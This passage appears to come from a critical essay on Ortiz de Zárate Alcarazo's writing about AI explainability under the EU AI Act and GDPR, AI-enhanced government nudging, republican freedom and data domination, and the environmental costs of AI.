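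Lower trust can also be appropriate. If an explanation reveals that a hiring program penalises career breaks, applicants are right to trust the program less. A better test of explanations than trust is whether they help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo comes close to this test when she asks for research on how to judge whether an explanation serves its purpose, but she still lists trust among the benefits of explainability in her conclusion.

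### From the 2021 proposal to the AI Act

She read the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act as making explainability compulsory in eight high-risk areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

This went further than the proposal's text. Article 13 required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their "users" to interpret the results, but "users" meant the organisations operating the systems. The information would have gone to a bank, for example, rather than to an applicant it refused. The list was also narrower than she suggests, because only specified uses within each area counted as high-risk. But the proposal covered some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, which her list leaves out.

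The adopted Act keeps this approach in Article 13, which now calls the organisations "deployers". Providers must give deployers instructions that cover a system's accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its results.

Article 86, which was not in the 2021 proposal, is closer to what she wanted. It gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes critical infrastructure, so it covers seven of her eight areas, and other laws can restrict it further. It would normally cover her loan applicant, because the Act lists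 assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

### The right to an explanation in data protection law

Her article also describes a dispute over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, includes a right to explanation. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in a recital. Scholars including Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended a right to explanation, while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no such right. She presents both positions without choosing between them.

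The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on February 27, 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

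The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is very close to the loan example in the Eunomía article. Under the ruling, a company also cannot refuse merely by citing trade secrets, as Northpointe did. It must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's rights.

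The three rules now give different people different information:

| Rule | Who must provide it | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The person subject to an automated decision | The procedure and principles applied to that person's data |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider | The organisation using the system | How to interpret and use the results |
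| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The person adversely affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 matters most when a human makes the final decision, since the GDPR rule concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The GDPR rule can still cover some of these cases, because the court held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

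### The timetable in late 2026

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for listed uses until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Negotiators agreed on changes to the Act on May 7, 2026, according to Gobierno de España's *La Unión Europea acuerda la propuesta de España de prohibir los 'deepfakes'* (2026), which announces a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. Article 13 is therefore probably not yet binding on systems such as credit scoring.

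The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The Commission's proposal postponed the chapter that contains Article 13, but not the one that contains Article 86. On a literal reading, people could demand explanations from August 2026, more than a year before providers had to supply the information that would help deployers give those explanations. But Article 86 depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which the proposal also postponed.

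Spain is still setting up enforcement. Its government has designated the AI oversight agency AESIA, in A Coruña, as the central authority and made the Banco de España responsible for the financial system, according to La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2026). The bill needed for enforcement was before Congress in June, with amendments due by June 30 (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026).

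### Comments on regulation and medical AI

She has also discussed European regulation in the press, including an April 2023 article in the Spanish newspaper ABC. That December, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023), she welcomed the provisional agreement on the AI Act as good news for Europeans. She supported strict requirements for high-risk uses and bans on social scoring and manipulation, and hoped other countries would follow. She said the law should be flexible enough to adapt to new technology but specific enough to prevent serious harm. She did not mention a right to an explanation or raise the doubts expressed in her essays about whether to adopt AI at all.

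Other experts who commented on the same page were less satisfied. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, feared the rules would leave Europe out of the development of large AI models. The lawyer Paloma Llaneza thought the law neglected generative AI for consumers. Ortiz de Zárate addressed neither concern in her comment, although the agreement included rules for models such as ChatGPT.

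A year earlier, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2022), she had commented on the Alzheimer's study by Felix Agbavor and Hualou Liang of Drexel University. Their GPT-3 system was right about 80% of the time on a set of 237 voice recordings. She called the results promising and wrote that they matched or exceeded those of conventional models and tests, but said that the sample was too small. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist at UAM, pointed out that the study compared the system only with other language-processing methods, not with the methods doctors currently use for early detection.

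Haya Coll also criticised the lack of a false positive rate, which matters if the public can use the tool. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease, and the system is right 80% of the time for both sick and healthy people. It would identify 40 of the sick people but also flag 190 healthy people, so only about one positive result in six would be correct.

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo asked for larger samples and for checks that the system works equally well for people of any gender, ethnicity, nationality or age. Researchers can run these checks by comparing the system's results with diagnoses, even if no one can explain how GPT-3 processes a sentence.

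## Freedom, nudging and the material cost of AI

In her article on explanations, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo largely accepts that banks and public offices will use AI, and asks what they owe the people affected. Two of her texts from 2023 are more critical. One is about governments that use AI to influence behaviour, and in the other she questions whether societies should adopt AI at all on present terms.

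### What AI could add to nudging

Nudging means steering people's choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them. In *Políticas conductuales inteligentes*, she compares a nudge to a GPS, which suggests a route but does not penalise a driver who ignores it. Nudges take advantage of the limits of human reason, such as people's tendency to stay with a default option, copy those around them and give too much weight to the present.

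Some nudges have had large effects without AI. In 2012 the British government began enrolling workers automatically in pension plans, which they were free to leave, and the number of people with a pension rose significantly. In Germany, making a green electricity tariff the default increased the number of customers on it tenfold.

She takes a four-step method from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, and considers what AI could add to each step:

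| Step | Usual method | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the aim | Officials choose a problem and a behaviour to change | Software that follows debates and emotions on social media and predicts a nudge's effects |
| Understand the context | Staff visit the place and observe people | Image recognition and language analysis, at lower cost |
| Intervene | Defaults, simpler forms, messages and reminders | Messages adapted to each person and sent when that person is most receptive |
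| Evaluate | Officials measure the results at the end | Measurement in real time, throughout the process |

The method requires the intervention to be easy, attractive, social and timely. To encourage people to pay tax, for example, a chatbot could explain the form, and a platform could run a lottery for everyone who pays. Software could also calculate how many similar people have already paid and predict what would happen to someone who does not pay.

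She also suggests using AI to identify people who tend to avoid tax and to understand why, by combining data about their emotions with tax and employment records. This goes beyond nudging, which leaves the decision to the taxpayer, because a list of likely evaders would be just as useful to a tax inspector.

She accepts that AI could make nudges more effective and cheaper, and so help people to live more healthily. She reviewed 41 articles on nudging in the public sector but did not test an AI nudge or study a real one, so her work does not show that these benefits occur. She says that public bodies do not yet use AI widely enough for such policies, and recommends looking for real cases.

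### From a push to a motorway

The title and stated aim of her earlier congress paper mention only the opportunities AI offers for nudging. In the published article she added the risks and ended by doubting whether AI nudges are compatible with liberal democracy.

Privacy is the most immediate problem. Personalised nudges need a lot of data, which are hard to make anonymous. Even someone's taste in music or films can reveal their sexual orientation. Biased data could also exaggerate the problems of some groups and hide those of others.

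Her main concern is autonomy. Defenders of nudging, such as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, often argue that it is compatible with liberal democracy because it changes behaviour only moderately. She replies that AI could make the effect strong enough to leave people few alternatives. For example, a system could profile students and invite certain groups to train for certain jobs. The students could refuse, but they might not realise how far the system had narrowed their choices.

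This is a good answer to Sunstein's argument, but a strong effect does not by itself show a loss of freedom. The German tariff had a very strong effect, yet customers could still leave it. It matters more whether people know about a nudge and can easily refuse it. People are less likely to know about personalised nudges. Anyone can see a standard default and criticise it in public, whereas a message written for one person may never reach anyone else. Her concern is therefore reasonable even if AI nudges turn out to be easy to resist.

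### Two assumptions about AI

In *Una ética para la inteligencia artificial*, an essay for the Spanish journal PAPELES, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2023) rejects two assumptions that she finds in almost all debates about AI. One is that its adoption is inevitable, and the other is that the technology is neutral, so that any good or harm depends on how people use it. Citing Langdon Winner, an American theorist of technology, she argues that AI is inherently political and that adopting it means committing to certain ideological projects.

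She supports this by citing problems of freedom, discrimination and ecology. Her examples of discrimination are again Amazon's recruiting tool and Gender Shades, whose figures she now gives correctly.

Her argument against neutrality does not show that societies can refuse AI. A technology can favour some interests over others and still be hard to reject, for instance if a country fears falling behind its rivals. She used similar reasoning in 2020, when she called human enhancement probably inevitable. Her argument works better for particular uses of AI than for AI as a whole. A city can refuse to let software decide who gets a benefit, even if it cannot stop companies elsewhere from developing AI.

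### Three ideas of freedom

The essay separates human autonomy from two ideas of freedom. A streaming service can illustrate all three:

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to think and decide for oneself. Viewers lose some of it if they stop looking beyond the films an algorithm recommends.
- **Freedom as non-interference** is the liberal idea that people are free if no one obstructs them. Viewers lose some of it if someone blocks a film they want to watch.
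- **Freedom as non-domination** is the republican idea that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will. Viewers lack it if the company could block any film without having to answer to anyone, even if it never does.

She worries less about films than about what follows if people also let algorithms recommend their food, university, holidays and partners.

Her example of interference is China's social credit system. In her account, it collects huge amounts of data on citizens and rewards or punishes them according to how civically they behave. Someone who misses medical appointments or crosses the road at a red light may eventually be unable to take international flights.

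Her only source for this is a 2019 news article in MIT Technology Review, and the linked passage is about travel bans that Chinese courts imposed on blacklisted people, not automatic penalties for jaywalking. The essay cites no research on how the system works or what part AI plays in it, so the example is a weak basis for conclusions about AI. Her philosophical point does not depend on the example, since any government that stops people from travelling interferes with them.

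Her example of domination is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants. He could count as free on the liberal view, because no one interferes with him, but republicans consider him unfree because he remains under his master's control. The idea is ancient. The historian Quentin Skinner, one of her main sources, explains in an interview with 3:16 AM that Roman law defined a slave as someone in the power of a master.

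She adds that republicans understand freedom in relation to the community and not the individual. This is misleading, since the slave in her own example is an individual. The community matters because people need laws and institutions to protect them from domination.

### Do companies dominate the people whose data they hold?

She applies the idea to companies in an argument that has two premises and a conclusion:

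1. People are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will.
2. Companies that hold people's data have this power over them.
3. People are therefore unfree even if the companies leave them alone.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, makes a similar argument about social media and advertising. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears targeted advertisements will spoil the surprise. No one has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid a power he cannot control.

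Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reject the first premise and defend freedom as non-interference. A liberal could say that the slave is unfree because even a kind master may change his mind, so interference remains likely. On this view, a company that is very unlikely to interfere takes away very little freedom.

The second premise is more open to doubt. Hamilton uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain of the other's choices. Companies can influence some choices by selecting what people see or refusing them credit. But a streaming service controls very little of a viewer's life compared with a master's almost total control over a slave. Domination is a matter of degree, so her conclusion that citizens cease to be free is too strong.

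The law also limits what companies can do at will. Under the GDPR, a company that receives data for one purpose cannot automatically use them for an unrelated one. People also have some rights to an explanation, which help them challenge a decision. If these rules worked perfectly, the second premise would be false for much of what companies do in Europe. But companies can still act with impunity if no one enforces the rules. *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, an opinion piece from the European Policy Centre, blames chronic under-enforcement for the power of companies such as Meta, which it accuses of using data from one service to support unrelated parts of its business.

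EU data protection rules may also change. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would let companies use personal data without consent to develop and run AI, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Many already do this, though the legal basis is disputed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. None of this is law yet, and Parliament is not expected to settle its position until February 2027.

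From a republican point of view, the loss of consent matters, but so does whether people can control a company through courts, regulators and elections. A permissive rule with strong enforcement might protect them better than a strict rule with weak enforcement.

Another objection is that people can leave a service, whereas a slave cannot leave a master. Hamilton replies that leaving can be extremely hard, because companies such as Google collect data through email and online documents that people need for work. Hamilton adds that those who leave still live under politicians and laws that the platforms may have influenced. The first reply is convincing for services that people depend on, but less so for a streaming service. The second also applies to newspapers and television, as Hamilton accepts, so it is not specific to AI.

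Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo's examples of bank credit, visas and border control are less open to the objection, since people often cannot do without them. But some of these involve the state rather than a company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Roman republican tradition had separate terms for domination by the state and by private parties. The remedies also differ, since a traveller needs a way to appeal against a border agency, while a platform's users may need a regulator or a realistic alternative.

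Republican ideas can also support the use of AI. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton discusses, say that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will and decisions would depend less on an official's mood or prejudice. They add that citizens must be able to contest those decisions. Hamilton agrees that the conditions matter, and wants to make companies accountable without preventing AI development. The republican argument is therefore a good reason to control who uses AI and how, but does not show that a society should reject it.

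### From the mine to the scrapheap

The ecological part of the essay, which fits the interest in ecofeminism listed on her Harvard profile, starts with expressions such as "the cloud" and "data farms", which make AI sound clean and almost weightless. She argues that AI is as material and polluting as a mine, and follows it through its supply chain.

Hardware requires copper, nickel, lithium and rare earths. Many of the deposits are in China and Russia, others are in countries such as Brazil, India, Chile and Bolivia, and very few are in Europe. Mining causes erosion, deforestation and water pollution, and people in mines, refineries and factories often work in terrible conditions. Ships carry the products to Europe, where data centres use large amounts of electricity to store and process data. Undersea cables carry much of the information. Much of Europe's electronic waste goes to countries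 such as Ghana and Pakistan, where it releases toxic gases and acidifies water.

She describes the physical damage AI causes but gives no figures for mining, cables or waste, so its scale is unclear. The same metals go into phones, power grids and electric cars, so AI is responsible for only part of the damage. She writes that AI needs far more infrastructure than industrial technologies did, but provides no comparison to support this.

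### How much of the cost is due to AI?

Most of her figures are for larger sectors of which AI is only a part:

| Her figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% of global CO₂ emissions | 2017 | All merchant shipping |
| 2.7% of the EU's electricity | 2018 | All European data centres |
| Sixth-largest user of electricity, if it were a country | 2011 | Cloud computing |
| As much electricity as the world's third most polluting country | 2012–2014 | The whole information and communications industry |
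| About 500 tonnes of CO₂ | Published in 2023 | Training GPT-3 |
| A year's electricity for about 175,000 Danish households | January 2023 | Electricity use at OpenAI |

Only the last two figures are specifically about AI or an AI company. The shipping figure is especially misleading, because ships carry everything from oil to furniture. Global CO₂ emissions are about 36 billion tonnes a year, so 3.1% is more than a billion tonnes, or about two million times her figure for training GPT-3. The figures for data centres, cloud computing and the wider industry also overlap, so they cannot be added together.

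She takes the GPT-3 estimate from a 2023 article in El País, which compares 500 tonnes of CO₂ to the emissions from driving to the Moon and back. The round trip is about 770,000 kilometres, so the car would have to emit 650 grams per kilometre, several times as much as an ordinary car. Either the estimate or the comparison must be wrong. The estimate for OpenAI is also tentative, but it draws attention to the electricity AI consumes after training, whenever people use it.

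Her figures are now too old to show the scale of AI's energy use. She cites a 2020 study for the European Commission, which predates ChatGPT and the construction boom that followed. The study projected that data centres would use 3.21% of the EU's electricity in 2030 if efficiency kept up with demand, and as much as 6% if it did not. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* describes an example of the growth since then, the Stratos Project, a planned complex of about 60 buildings in Utah that developers announced in April 2026. At full capacity it would use an estimated 9 gigawatts, twice as much electricity as the whole state uses now.

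This supports her view that AI has a large material cost, and the link to AI is clearer than in most of her own examples. But it is a plan for one exceptionally large site, not a measurement, and cannot be used to update her figure for Europe. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so figures for its training don't show the material cost of training 2026 models.

### Climate benefits and greenwashing

Supporters of AI can acknowledge these harms and argue that the benefits outweigh them. Software that helps a power grid waste less energy, for example, may prevent more emissions than it causes. AI may also bring other benefits, such as better medical diagnosis, that a society considers worth some pollution.

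Her nudging article offers some support for this view. People use less energy when they know others around them do the same, and she suggests that AI could make such messages more effective. But the German tariff worked without AI. A fair calculation should credit AI only with savings that a simpler method would not have achieved.

In the PAPELES essay, she doubts claims by politicians, companies and academics that AI is essential to fighting climate change. She suggests that such claims may serve as greenwashing and may help to justify unlimited consumption in the West.

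A company can use a true claim as greenwashing, so its motives do not show whether AI reduces emissions. Finding out would require comparing the emissions AI saves with those from making the hardware, training and running the models, and any extra consumption AI encourages. Ortiz de Zárate cites no such comparison, so her doubts are a good reason to ask for evidence but do not show that the benefits are too small.

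### AI as an extractive industry

She concludes that AI is an industry that extracts natural resources, data and bodies. She does not explain what extracting bodies means, though the essay's closest example is the treatment of workers in mines and factories. *Colonialismo Digital y Justicia Climática* (2026) develops a similar criticism from dependency theory, which attributes some countries' poverty to their economic relationship with richer ones. In this account, decision-making centres in the Global North depend on places in the Global South that supply resources and suffer the damage.

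The word "extraction" covers two different kinds of harm. Mining removes ore and may ruin the land around it. When a company copies someone's data, the person still has the data but loses control over how others use it. These harms need separate remedies. Longer-lasting hardware and less mining would reduce the first, while stricter data protection could make companies more accountable for the second.
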